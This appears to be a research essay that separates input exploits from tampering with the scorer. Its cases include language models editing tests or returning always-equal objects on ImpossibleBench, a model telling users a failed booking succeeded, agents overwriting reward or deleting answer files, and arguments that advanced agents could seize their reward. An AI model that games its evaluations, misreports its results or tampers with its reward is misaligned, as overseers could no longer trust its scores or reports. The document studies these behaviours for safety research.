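*Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a short post, reserves the word "wireheading" for this kind of interference with the reward signal and uses separate terms for changing the reward function and for changing its inputs. Majha and colleagues use "wireheading" for all three. They also distinguish altering a single result, such as one observation, from altering the process that produces it, such as the function that turns the world into observations.

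Majha and colleagues simulated tampering with several of these targets. Their agents moved around grids of 7 × 7 to 20 × 20 tiles, looking for a tile that dispensed reward. Each grid also had a blue tile that interfered with the scoring. In one version, it replaced the reward signal with a number of about 10¹⁶. In others, it changed the reward function so that every location earned the maximum, or changed the observations so that the agent seemed to be surrounded by gold. The agents went to the blue tile and used it.

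Agents with limited computing power sometimes missed this opportunity, and they took it consistently only when the researchers let them plan far enough ahead. Access to the blue tile was the same in both cases, so the extra planning made the difference. But the agents started out knowing the layout of the grid, except for the position of the ordinary reward dispenser. The experiment therefore tests whether a planner will use a shortcut it already knows about, not how an agent would discover one.

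### Running other code: *Super Mario World*

A scorer can start with a sound rule, data and record and still produce a false score if the computer stops running the scorer's instructions and runs others. A well-known example comes from *Super Mario World*, a Super Nintendo game in which certain sequences of button presses make the console run code that the player has entered through the controllers. Everitt and colleagues note that a player could, in principle, use this to redefine the game's score.

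*Submission #4156* (Masterjun, 2014) explains the method. Masterjun makes tool-assisted runs, in which the player works out the button presses for every frame in advance on an emulator and a machine then plays them back. Masterjun first uses ordinary-looking moves to put the game's moving objects in chosen positions, then swaps the item in the mouth of Yoshi, Mario's dinosaur, for a flying block, and uses another glitch to create a type of object that the finished game never uses. When the game looks up the routine for this object, it reads the wrong entry and jumps to an area of memory whose contents depend on the positions of the moving objects. From there it jumps to the memory that holds the state of the controllers, and the console begins to run button presses as instructions.

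After about 100 seconds of set-up play, Masterjun could enter code at nearly 3,000 bytes per second. Each controller has 16 buttons, which supply two bytes per reading, and eight controllers are read three times per frame, for a total of 48 bytes per frame. Cowan reports in *Speedrunners make Super Mario World reprogram itself to play Pong, Snake* that players used the eight emulated controllers, and no keyboard, to build playable minigames inside the running game.

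Another run by Masterjun used the same set-up to jump straight to the game's ending, and the judge of the 2014 submission called it a world record. If the metric is the time taken to reach the ending, the run scored better than any player could by finishing the levels. The organizers of such contests allow this, so the record is legitimate under their rules. A researcher training an agent to play the game would presumably call the same button presses tampering, because she would have intended different conditions.

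The route depended on Masterjun's knowledge of how the game stores its objects and looks up their routines. Masterjun also thanks another player for help with assembly language, a low-level language for writing processor instructions. Digital Trends describes a later attempt, using standard controllers and no emulator, that took almost an hour of exact input, in which a single mistake would have undone everything. The case shows that a path from button presses to the score exists in a commercial game, and that people found and used it because they understood the game's memory, not through a search for high scores. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues judged hacks of this kind to be beyond the reinforcement-learning agents of the time in most environments.

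## Cases that fall between the two

Masterjun's run of *Super Mario World* can also be described as an input exploit. Masterjun left the console and cartridge unaltered, and the hardware reached the ending by processing a sequence of button presses as it would any other. On this description, the button presses are an unusual input to an unchanged machine, much as the five-number sorter is an unusual input to the engineer's script.

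### Redrawing the boundary of the scorer

The same move works for every act of tampering, which makes it the most serious objection to the distinction. The scorer can be defined as everything that happens between an action and the recorded number. In the sorting search, F(x) is then the number in the results file after candidate x runs on the engineer's computer from a given state of its disk and memory. Leaving chance aside, F is a fixed function, because the same program started from the same state always leads to the same number. The candidate that edits the script has a high F(x) and a low V(x), so it is an input exploit for F.

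Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, built a theory that treats the two routes alike. In their model, each state s of the world has a true reward Ṙ(s), and the agent observes

R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s)),

where the corruption function C describes how the reward goes wrong in state s, if it does. In the CoastRunners boat race, C raises the observed reward on the circular route, where the true reward is 0. A hypothetical house robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, and there C turns any true reward into 1. An agent that hijacks its reward channel reaches a set of states where the observed reward is very different from the true one. The paper points out that a list of true and observed rewards would do just as well as C, so the model has no place for how the two came apart.

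"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" examines how well an agent can do when some of its rewards are false. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and a smaller one for baking cakes. The shower reward may be false, but the robot can't rule out that the shower reward is right and the cake reward is false. In general, if some true rewards Ṙ would explain what the agent observes, the reversed rewards 1 − Ṙ explain it equally well with a different corruption function. Over t steps, the agent's true rewards under the two explanations add up to t, so the better it does under one, the worse it does under the other. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that if any reward could be false in any way, no agent's worst-case shortfall is less than half that of the worst possible agent. An optimizer that sees only its scores can't tell whether a high score comes from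 an input exploit, tampering or success.

The engineer is in a better position, because she can look inside the computer. Let θ₀ be the state of the scorer before the candidate runs (the script, the answer file, the running process and the record), and θ₁ its state once the candidate has taken effect. Then

F(x) = f(x; θ₁).

A candidate that tampers gets a high f(x; θ₁) but would have got a low f(x; θ₀), whereas an input exploit would score high with either. The objection is right that nothing in the physics of the computer distinguishes θ from the rest, so the engineer has to say which parts count as the scorer. She can do so because she knows what she built them for, even though merging everything into F omits that information.

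Some outputs are hard to classify even when the parts are labelled. If the scoring script turns each printed line into a list by running it as code, a common shortcut, a candidate could print an instruction that empties the answer file. The candidate only prints, as it is supposed to, and the scorer runs the harmful step. An untouched copy of the script would respond to the same text in the same way. This is still tampering, because scoring an input exploit must leave the scorer unchanged, and here scoring the output empties the answer file.

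### Where writers draw the line

People have used at least three criteria to separate the two. Leike, Krueger and colleagues asked in 2018 whether the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* also considers the designer's intended conditions, so some changes to the process are acceptable. Dharna and colleagues classify a case by the fix it needs: if the reward is flawed, the designers generally have to revise what they reward, and if the environment is too loose, they have to fix a bug or enforce a constraint they had left unstated.

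All three criteria separate the five-number sorter from the candidate that edits the script, but catalogues of real behaviour divide the two categories differently. *RH-Detect* (2026), a collection of reward-hacking examples from eleven datasets, limits "reward tampering" to changes in the code that computes the reward, such as replacing a checking function with one that always passes. It classifies changes to the tests as "evaluation gaming", along with hard-coded answers. Wang and colleagues group both rewritten tests and camera-angle tricks with reward tampering.

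### An overflow and a crash

In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolutionary search to design software for braking aircraft that land on a carrier. As Lehman and colleagues recount, the aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt expected a long search, but it found nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. This happened because a force too large for the simulator to store rolled over to zero, just as a 16-bit counter goes from 65,535 back to 0. An enormous force could therefore register as zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot and gave a perfect score.

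The brake is an input exploit, even though the arithmetic went wrong while the program was running. The computer carried out the simulator's code as written, and the code stayed the same. Any other controller that produced the same force would have got the same false reading. A buffer overflow, the bug in one of Amodei and colleagues' examples, can amount to tampering, because data too long for its allotted space spills into neighbouring memory, which may hold the score or the scorer's instructions.

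In another of Lehman and colleagues' cases, a program won games by crashing its opponents. Students in a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One entry was a neural network whose output format let it choose squares extremely far away. The network evolved to make such a move right away, which won many games. The opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match.

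This is tampering if the opponents are the instrument that measures how well the network plays, since the network broke them, but if they are part of the game, the network made a move that the tournament's rules overrated. The possible repairs don't settle the question, because each puts the fault somewhere else. The organisers could have limited the coordinates, refused to count a crash as a loss, or told students to store only the occupied squares. An input exploit is probably the better description, because tournament players are free to affect their opponents through their moves, and nobody seems to have ruled out distant moves.

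### An answer equal to everything

A software test usually compares the value a program returns with the expected value. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave language models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. In one version, the tests required two different answers to the same question, for example that f(2) equal both 4 and 5, which is impossible for any number. Some models passed by returning a custom object whose equality method always returns "true".

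The trick works because the Python comparison f(2) == 5 normally runs the equality method of the object on the left. That method is part of the language when f(2) returns an ordinary number, but when it returns the custom object, the method comes from the program under test, so the candidate's own code determines whether the test passes. The test file and the language are unchanged, which suggests an input exploit. But if the scoring rule is "compare these two numbers", the object has replaced the comparison, and hardly any test author would intend to allow that.

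When Zhong and colleagues made the test files read-only and restored any altered ones before scoring, models could no longer pass by editing tests. They could still pass by using the always-equal object, or by recognising a particular test and returning the expected result. On this evidence, the object belongs with the input exploits, since protecting the test files doesn't prevent its use.

The classification of the always-equal object affects any count of tampering. Zhong and colleagues sorted the successful cheating on contradictory versions of SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, into four methods, one of which was using such an object. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 percent of cases, so the object's classification makes little difference to their totals. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14 percent of the time, so reclassifying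 the object would change their share of tampering by more than 14 percentage points.

### Wins that another program earned

The StarCraft II agents that farmed regenerating shields also learned to avoid fighting by running out of the area in which the training software controlled their units. Outside it, control went back to the game's built-in computer player, which was good enough to earn the reward for them. Dharna and colleagues report that this happened in the first experiments without shaping rewards. The agents' reward kept rising, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to win small battles.

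The score accurately recorded how the battles went, but it overstated how well the agents themselves could fight, which is what the researchers wanted to measure. No part of the scoring changed, so this is an input exploit, though an odd one because another program produced much of the output.

The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in player no longer took over, so Dharna and colleagues class the case as a weakness in the environment. Had the researchers penalised the handover instead, they would have classed it as a flaw in the reward. They had similar difficulty classifying a simulated game of hide-and-seek, in which the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever across an endless plain. The researchers in that case both enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. The repair is a poor guide to what the agents did, because somebody chooses it afterwards.

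Using another program can also be legitimate. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model played chess against a strong opponent and only a win counted. The instructions described a test of "your ability to play chess". Astra used the chess engine Stockfish in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never disclosed the engine in its final answer. When Hoang replaced "your ability" with "your own reasoning", Astra used the engine in only one of ten games and lost nine.

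Hoang argues that "your ability" could reasonably include the tools at hand, and that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one. Hoang's result weakens the case that Astra knowingly cheated but doesn't rule it out, since Astra may have understood the original wording and complied only when the instruction became more explicit. Brendan Long replies that a system that needs such precise wording is itself dangerous. Hoang could try 41 variants to see which worked, but a user with a real task has to know beforehand what the system will do.

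The ambiguity here is about V, what the testers wanted, and doesn't blur the distinction between the two routes. If the testers were content for Astra to use an engine, its wins deserved their score; otherwise, they were input exploits. Either way, Astra didn't tamper with the metric, because using the engine changed neither the rules of the game nor the recorded results.

### Buckets and hallucinations

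The tomato garden in *AI Safety Gridworlds* is harder to place. It contains a bucket that makes every plant look watered for as long as the agent stands on the bucket's square. Leike and colleagues count using the bucket as reward gaming, but distinguish it slightly from the boat's circling because the agent changes what it sees. They ask how the agent could know that the bucket is not an ingenious solution, like a sprinkler that waters all the tomatoes, and it couldn't know this from reward alone.

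Within the scoring chain, the bucket counts as tampering with data. The rule still counts the plants that look watered, but their appearance no longer depends on the tomatoes' actual condition. Yet the reward-tampering paper describes tampering with a reward function's input as "a specific variety of gaming", in which false input leads the function to give an undeserved reward. The two categories overlap because one view considers only the rule, which is unchanged but overrates an input, while the other starts from the garden, where the connection between the plants and the data is broken.

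A photograph in front of a camera raises the same problem. The camera still works and shows whatever is in front of it, so its relation to the world as a whole hasn't changed. The paper's definition therefore refers only to features that matter for the task, such as where the diamonds are. The definition also allows for normal variation, which explains why the robot hand that hid its object can count as an input exploit. The researchers expected a hand to move about in the picture. The difference is one of degree, though, and a hand pressed against the lens would count as tampering because it would block the view as a bucket does.

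Dharna and colleagues report on an agent trained to reach the Oracle, a character in NetHack who lives somewhere between levels 4 and 9 of the dungeon. The agent was credited with success in an unprecedented 40 percent of attempts, but it achieved this by staying on the first level. There it hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which made the agent's character hallucinate. Hallucination makes every monster's appearance keep changing at random. Often, a monster next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle, and the reward function registered a success. Hallucination is an ordinary part of NetHack, so the game's designers would presumably see nothing wrong with the display, but it gave false data to the researchers, who relied on it to check the agent's progress.

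### Raters who change their minds

When the scorer is a person, every output changes the scorer a little, because reading it changes what they know. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They call the resulting behaviour "feedback gaming", but note that influencing feedback can also be seen as "feedback tampering".

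Their settings fall at different points between the two. In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied. The user already liked agreement, so this is an input exploit. In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. It learned to report that the booking had succeeded, so the user rated it on false information.

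The setting closest to tampering involved users who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, so more users went ahead, and it got better ratings by changing what happened to the users rating it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

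Even here, the scorer didn't change in a strict software sense, since the language model that played the user kept the same parameters and only received a different conversation. A real person has no comparable fixed part, so asking whether the scorer changed helps little. The classification then has to depend mainly on the conditions under which the ratings were meant to be given. People want answers to change their minds by informing them, and they don't want a system to mislead them for the sake of a rating.

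### Why keep a fuzzy line

Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between their categories "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the constraints of the environment together specify the task. The cases above suggest that the line between input exploits and tampering is fuzzy too, especially when the agent can change the environment that the scorer's data come from.

The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues argued. Longer test lists would defeat the five-number sorter but wouldn't stop a candidate that edits the script. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues' read-only tests worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, and less well on models that used other methods. No one could have predicted this difference from knowing only that the models had earned undeserved scores.

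### Scoring known outputs again

One practical test, which doesn't come from any of the papers above, uses two reference programs, one known to be good and one known to be bad. The engineer scores both, runs the candidate, and then scores both again without resetting anything. If either score is different, something in the scoring has changed and stayed changed after the candidate finished. In the sorting search, the good program could be a standard sorting routine, which scores 100, and the bad one could be a program that prints nothing, which scores 0.

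| Candidate | Good reference afterwards | Bad reference afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts only the first five entries | 100 | 0 |
| Empties the answer file | 0 | 100 |
| Edits the script so that everything matches | 100 | 100 |
| Swaps the equality check in memory, then exits | 100 | 0 |
| Leaves a process running that overwrites each result with 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the case of the edited script, she needs the bad reference because a good program gets 100 with or without the edit. A change in either score is strong evidence of lasting tampering if she can rule out other causes, such as a noisy scorer, a failed disk or, for a reward model, further training that its designers planned.

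Unchanged scores are weaker evidence. The test misses any tampering that lasts only while the candidate runs, such as the swap in memory, which disappears when the process ends. It also misses a candidate that overwrites only its own result, and an edited script that gives 100 only to outputs containing a certain word. To catch these, the engineer needs the locked machine, where the candidate can't reach the scorer and its own score would drop.

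A changed scorer could also treat the references as a special case, and this might happen without any foresight. Lehman and colleagues describe how the researcher Charles Ofria measured digital organisms in an isolated test environment so that he could remove any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms evolved to recognise them and stop replicating. Varying the inputs helped, but some organisms then got through by only sometimes performing the tasks that sped up their replication.

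The aircraft brake, the always-equal object and the StarCraft agents would not change the reference scores. The bucket would change them only while the agent stood on its square. In the tic-tac-toe tournament, the scores would change if nobody had restarted the crashed programs, because even a weak player beats an opponent that isn't running. A person who now believes that smoking is harmless might rate a bad answer about it more highly than before, but a simulated user who starts each conversation afresh would rate it the same.

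## The argument that tampering needs a model of the scorer

A program that sorts only five entries is a half-finished sorting program, so a search for sorting programs is likely to come across it. A program that empties the answer file and prints nothing isn't a stage on the way to sorting. The asymmetry claim, that blind variation mostly finds input exploits while an informed optimizer can also aim at tampering, generalises from this difference. The argument for it has five steps:

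1. Few of the variations that a search can produce touch the scorer, its data, its execution or its record.
2. Tampering usually takes several correct steps, and an attempt that gets only some of them right earns nothing extra.
3. A blind search must therefore hit on the whole sequence by chance.
4. An optimizer that models the scoring can derive the sequence.
5. So greater knowledge opens routes to tampering that a larger blind search mostly does not.

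### Counting the trials

Some invented numbers for the sorting search show how large the difference can be. Suppose that candidates use a language of 50 commands, and that emptying the answer file takes four of them in order: go to the script's folder, open the answer file, delete its contents and save it. If a blind search picks four commands at random, each has a 1 in 50 chance of being right, so the whole sequence has a chance of (1/50)⁴. When every trial succeeds with the same probability p, the average wait is 1/p trials, which here is

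50⁴ = 6,250,000.

Suppose also that one candidate in 1,000 is an input exploit such as the five-number sorter. The search then finds an exploit after about 1,000 trials, and the chance that it has emptied the answer file by that point is about 1 in 6,250. The exploit already scores 100 percent, the maximum, so once exploits fill the population, tampering gives a candidate no advantage in selection. If the score had no upper limit, tampering could still produce a higher score than any exploit.

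If the optimizer has a model of the scoring that picks the right command with probability 0.3 at each of the four steps, the average wait falls to 1/0.3⁴, or about 123 trials. The model is wrong more often than right at each step, but with it the optimizer empties the answer file about 50,000 times sooner than blind search does, and about eight times sooner than blind search finds an exploit.

A model of the scoring would also speed up the search for input exploits, but by at most 1,000 times for an exploit that blind search finds in 1,000 trials, compared with up to 6.25 million times for a tampering route that takes blind search 6.25 million trials. The model therefore helps most with whatever blind search rarely finds. That includes intricate input exploits, so the argument depends on tampering usually being harder to find by blind search than input exploits are.

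*Evolution through Large Models* (2022) shows the same pattern with real code. The researchers took a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They introduced up to five bugs, misnaming the four variables one at a time and then changing the two to a three, and tested whether a single edit could fix them all. The random mutation used in genetic programming became exponentially less likely to succeed as the number of bugs grew, and it never fixed all five in 100,000 trials. A language model trained on human programmers' changes could fix all five, and its success rate dropped only at the fifth bug, which was a different kind of error.

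This supports the idea that blind search struggles with several coupled changes when only the complete set counts. It also shows that the argument's title is a little too strong, because the language model had learned how programmers tend to change code but had no model of the tests that would judge its repair. Similarly, a language model trained on thousands of test scripts might guess where an answer file is without examining the engineer's script. The calculation requires only that the optimizer guess each step better than chance, and general knowledge of software can make that possible.

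Such knowledge is now common in evolutionary search. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) calls genetic programming a particularly active application of language models. The model generates the altered programs, and an ordinary evolutionary loop selects among them. Such a search isn't blind in the sense the argument requires, even if the loop uses only scores.

### Short routes and partial credit

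The 6.25 million figure assumes a route of exactly four commands, with no credit until the last one. The averages change a great deal under other assumptions.

| Route to tampering | Blind search | Model that is right 30% of the time at each step |
|---|---|---|
| One command | 50 trials | 3 trials |
| Two commands, no credit until the end | 2,500 | 11 |
| Four commands, no credit until the end | 6,250,000 | 123 |
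| Eight commands, no credit until the end | about 39 trillion | about 15,000 |
| Four commands, credit for each | 200 | 13 |

Blind search usually finds the input exploit first if tampering takes more than 1,000 trials. With these numbers, any tampering route that needs two or more commands and gives no partial credit takes more than that. A one-command route takes fewer trials, and blind search tampers long before it finds the five-number sorter.

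Giving credit for each command has a similar effect. The search can keep a partial sequence that scores a little better and try adding new commands to the end. Each addition takes 50 trials on average, so four take 200, and the model's advantage shrinks from about 50,000-fold to 15-fold. A scorer could give this kind of credit by accident. If the language had a command that blanked a single stored answer, a candidate that printed nothing would gain 5 percentage points for each of the twenty answers it blanked.

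Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, measured how much partial credit matters to a blind search. They used digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. An organism earned extra processing time by performing logic operations on 32-bit strings. The hardest operation, EQU, marks the positions where two strings agree. The shortest program the researchers could write for it took 19 instructions.

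Of the 50 populations in which the eight simpler operations also earned processing time, 23 evolved EQU. None of the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU evolved it, even though they tested more distinct programs on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). The researchers wanted the organisms to perform EQU, so the experiment is not direct evidence about tampering, but it does show that a larger blind search can be a poor substitute for intermediate rewards.

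EQU didn't depend on a fixed sequence of simpler operations. Lenski and colleagues also withheld the reward for one or two of these operations at a time, in 36 combinations, and EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. Not every step had to raise the score, either. In one population, the mutation just before EQU appeared cut the organism's fitness by more than half, and EQU stopped working when the researchers reversed that mutation. An incomplete attempt at tampering could likewise survive for a while without raising the score, or even while lowering it.

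Candidates can also develop most of the code needed for tampering while being rewarded for ordinary work. In that same population, the first organism to perform EQU needed 35 instructions for it, and 22 of them also served simpler functions. Suppose the engineer asks candidates to print their sorted lists and save a copy to a file. Successful candidates will already contain commands for opening, writing and saving files. Changing one file name could make a candidate save its copy over the stored answers, so that whatever it printed would match. If the answer file is one of 50 names that the search can substitute, finding it takes about 50 trials that change the name. Building the same program from an empty one would take many steps, but the candidates have already been rewarded for all of them except the file name change.

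### How much the search can reach

The original calculation also assumes that a candidate consists of exactly four commands. A random program of 20 commands has about a 1 in 1,670 chance of containing the right four in the right order, with others in between. If the other 16 never interfered, tampering would be almost as common as the exploit. In a real language they often would, for instance by opening a different file or crashing the program, so blind search would probably need between 1,670 and 6.25 million trials on average. It would need fewer if several different sequences worked. The number of trials needed to find one known route is therefore an upper limit on the number needed to find any route.

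The designer largely determines whether variations touch the scorer at all. *Evolution through Large Models* points out that in conventional genetic programming, people deliberately choose the language and the kinds of mutation so that random changes are reasonably likely to be useful. If the engineer leaves out every command that can alter a file, and the candidates have no other way to do so, neither a blind nor an informed optimizer can tamper with the answer file. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* notes that tampering can occur when an agent acts in the same environment that computes its rewards. The sorting search meets this condition because the candidates run on the computer that holds the script.

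A designer can misjudge this reach, though. Players can rewrite the code of *Super Mario World* using only button presses, which a list of the available actions would not suggest. Here, the rarity of button sequences that do this protects the scorer only while the optimizer has to search blindly, the situation the asymmetry claim describes best.

Having a model of the scorer doesn't guarantee success either. The figure of 123 trials treats each attempt as a fresh guess, but an agent that wrongly believes the answers are in a database will repeat that mistake however many trials it gets. Longer routes also leave more room for error. A route of eight commands takes about 15,000 trials, so the agent would probably find an input exploit first. An agent that can look at the folder after each command does much better, because it can correct a wrong step before going on. It averages the 13 trials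 shown in the table without any credit from the scorer, since error messages and file listings show its progress.

The division between blind and informed optimizers can break down during training. A reply in the forum thread *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a network that repeatedly chooses between two options, only one of which pays. A simple network learns by trial and error to choose the left option, and keeps choosing it after the payoff moves to the right. Under the same training method, a network that has a memory and receives a history of its rewards learns to switch after the old option fails to pay a few times, without further training. The training method has no model of the payoff, but it produces a network that in effect has one. The reply adds that evolution similarly produced people, who can model their surroundings and plan.

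The network in this example tracks which option gives a reward but has no model of how the reward is computed, so it is far from deriving the four commands. But the example undermines the inference that if a search is blind, its candidates must be blind too. Given enough time and a rich enough language, a search that receives only scores could produce a candidate that reads the script and works out the rest while it runs.

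The asymmetry claim therefore holds when the route to the scorer is long, partial attempts earn little, and the variation operators rarely produce changes that touch the scorer. It is weak when a single ordinary-looking change is enough to tamper with the scorer. Blind variation has reached the scorer in some evolutionary experiments.

### Predictions about more capable systems

The 2021 revision of the reward-tampering paper comes close to making the asymmetry claim. Everitt and his co-authors wrote that tampering might become increasingly common as reinforcement-learning agents improved in areas such as planning and predicting what actions would do in unfamiliar environments. They reasoned that people can see how tampering would raise a reward, so nothing in principle prevents an advanced learning system from seeing it too. One of their hypothetical agents receives wireless updates from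 its manufacturer and works out that it could design its own update to replace its reward function with one that always gives the maximum. The example fits the argument well, since a malformed update would presumably earn the agent nothing.

The paper leaves open how much understanding an agent would need. It says tampering might take advanced causal reasoning, but it also cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that "competence often precedes comprehension". Its possible real-world case is the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. If this is true, and the algorithms are meant to provide useful content, they already tamper. An algorithm could learn to do this without representing emotions at all, because a slight change in mood would bring a few more likes and each further change a few more, as if every command in the four-command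 route earned credit.

In online debate about whether trained agents pursue reward, some participants expect that model-based agents that explore creatively would more easily find ways to wirehead than other agents would. Such an agent could try a route that random exploration had never started, so the lack of partial credit would hinder it less.

Wang and colleagues' survey describes language models moving up its four levels of reward hacking as they become more capable and optimization intensifies. At the lowest level, a model exaggerates surface features that tend to get high scores, such as length, formatting and agreement with the user. At the next, it skips the work but produces something that looks like the result. For example, it may guess an answer and invent a derivation, which a scorer that checks only final answers can't distinguish from a real one. At the evaluator level, the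 model starts to treat the judge as something it can manipulate, for instance by including text that makes a language-model judge approve regardless of quality. The survey calls this start of evaluator modelling a "phase transition". At the environment level, the model changes what the evaluation depends on, by rewriting tests or suppressing error logs.

The order roughly fits the asymmetry claim, since the two lower levels are input exploits and the highest is largely tampering. But Wang and colleagues defined the levels by sorting known examples by what they exploit, guided by their own hypothesis about what causes reward hacking. They didn't follow models through the levels to measure when each one began. The survey also links the levels to different settings, associating surface features mainly with training on preferences and test rewriting with coding agents. A chatbot that only answers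 questions has no tests to rewrite, however capable it is, so the order could reflect growing access as much as growing knowledge.

The survey cites an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which training on easier kinds of gaming made models more likely to manipulate their reward later. This is evidence that one behaviour can lead to the other. But the researchers chose the order of the tasks, so the experiment can't show that models would go through the stages in that order by themselves.

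### Being able to tamper and trying to

These trial counts assume that the informed optimizer tries to tamper in every trial. If it tries in only one trial out of 100, the average wait for the four-command route rises from 123 to about 12,300 trials, which is longer than blind search takes to find the exploit. If it never tries, its knowledge has no effect on the amount of tampering. The argument supports the claim that an informed optimizer can target the scorer, but doesn't establish whether it will.

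Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, gives a reason to distinguish modeling a scorer from tampering with it. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy that collects the most reward, but they rely on conditions that Turner thinks real-world agents won't meet. An agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself, so a sensible agent leaves many untried, perhaps including every action that would give it control of its reward. Turner also imagines an agent that has been rewarded for putting away trash. The agent understands that pressing its own reward button would train it to press the button again, and it declines because it would then stop putting away trash. It has a correct model of its scorer and uses that model to avoid tampering. Turner limits his claims to a class of model-free training methods.

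Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach a more worrying conclusion about an idealised agent that has to infer its goal from what it observes. If people send it a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward. No observation can refute this, because the reward arrives either way, and it gives the agent a reason to take control of the reward. This agent treats reward as evidence about what it should pursue, whereas in Turner's account reward shapes what an agent cares about without necessarily becoming its goal. Two agents that know the same things about the scoring, and have the same chance of getting the four commands right, could therefore behave quite differently.

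## How often blind variation has reached the scorer

Blind variation has no aims and no beliefs about its scorer, so whether it tampers with the scorer depends only on what random changes produce and which results selection keeps. Lehman and colleagues compiled the best-known record of its surprising results by asking researchers in digital evolution for first-hand stories. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes.

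In many of the anecdotes, the solution deserved its score. In one, researchers searched for the fastest way for a six-legged robot to walk without its feet touching the ground, which they had thought impossible. The search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, which was odd but met the requirement.

### Sorting the anecdotes

The table below sorts the undeserved scores into input exploits, tampering and borderline cases. Lehman and colleagues group the stories by the kind of surprise, so this classification is this report's, and another reader might classify some cases differently. They count 32 anecdotes but print them under 27 headings, several of which cover more than one story. The table counts each separate way of getting an undeserved score, which gives 19 cases.

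| Class | Cases | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Input exploit | 15 | Tall creatures that fell over instead of walking; two kinds of creature that scored as jumpers without jumping; swimmers and jumpers that used errors in simulated physics (two cases); robots that walked up walls; an aircraft brake that overflowed a force calculation; a lens more than 20 metres thick; carbon atoms all at one point; absurd layers of rock; networks that ignored what their food looked like; organisms that stopped replicating during a test; programs that returned an empty list; programs that slept forever; a video-game player that repeated a free kill |
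| Borderline | 3 | A tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents; soft robots that made their simulator less precise; a video-game player that set off an unexplained bug |
| Tampering | 1 | A program that deleted the files holding the correct answers |

Most of the input exploits follow the patterns described earlier. The carbon atom example comes from a search for low-energy arrangements that William Punch ran with a group of physicists, using the physicists' model of the forces between atoms. The model had no rule against two atoms sharing a position, and the search put all of them at the same point. The physicists fixed this, but gave up on the collaboration after the next results broke a different physical law.

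The networks were supposed to learn during their lifetimes which objects were poisonous. But the experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could get every choice right by eating every second item. Some of the best networks ignored most of their sensor input.

The soft robots are borderline because their bodies affected how the scorer ran. To save computing time, the simulator used larger time steps for robots made of fewer cells. Robots evolved with only a few cells, and the steps became so large that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back up, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The robots changed how precisely they were scored, but only through a setting that the researchers had deliberately linked to body size.

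Tampering accounts for 1 of the 19 cases, or 4 counting all the borderline ones. Neither figure is a rate, because researchers submitted these stories for being surprising and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. This selection may overrepresent tampering, since a program that destroys its own answer key makes a good story, or underrepresent it, since a candidate that corrupts a results file can look like an ordinary software fault, which someone fixes and forgets.

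The collection also contains little evidence about searches in which tampering was possible. In 16 of the 19 cases, the search evolved things like bodies, controllers, lenses, moves in a game or organisms confined to a virtual machine. As far as the accounts show, none of these could open a file or change the program that scored them. The other three cases come from GenProg, a system that evolves ordinary computer programs and runs them, and one of the three is the deletion. Three cases are far too few for an estimate, but they suggest that lack of access explains much of the low overall count.

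### The deleted target files

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving a program that fails at least one test, usually scoring each altered copy by the number of tests it passes. In the experiment Lehman and colleagues describe, text files stored the correct outputs, and a copy scored better the closer its output came to them.

After several generations, many candidates with perfect scores suddenly appeared. The researchers inspected these programs by hand and found they were still clearly broken. One candidate had deleted all the target files when it ran. The test function awarded a perfect score when the files were missing, so that candidate and its peers all received one.

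For this story, Lehman and colleagues cite Schulte, Forrest and Weimer's *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, which describes a version of the method that alters low-level machine instructions. Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, told the story slightly differently in a talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013). He said the tests compared the candidate's output file with a trusted one, and GenProg's "fix" was to delete the trusted file and output nothing. The missing file presumably matched the empty output, much as blank matched blank in the sorting example.

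Either way, this is tampering with data. The programs earned their perfect scores only because the answer files were gone.

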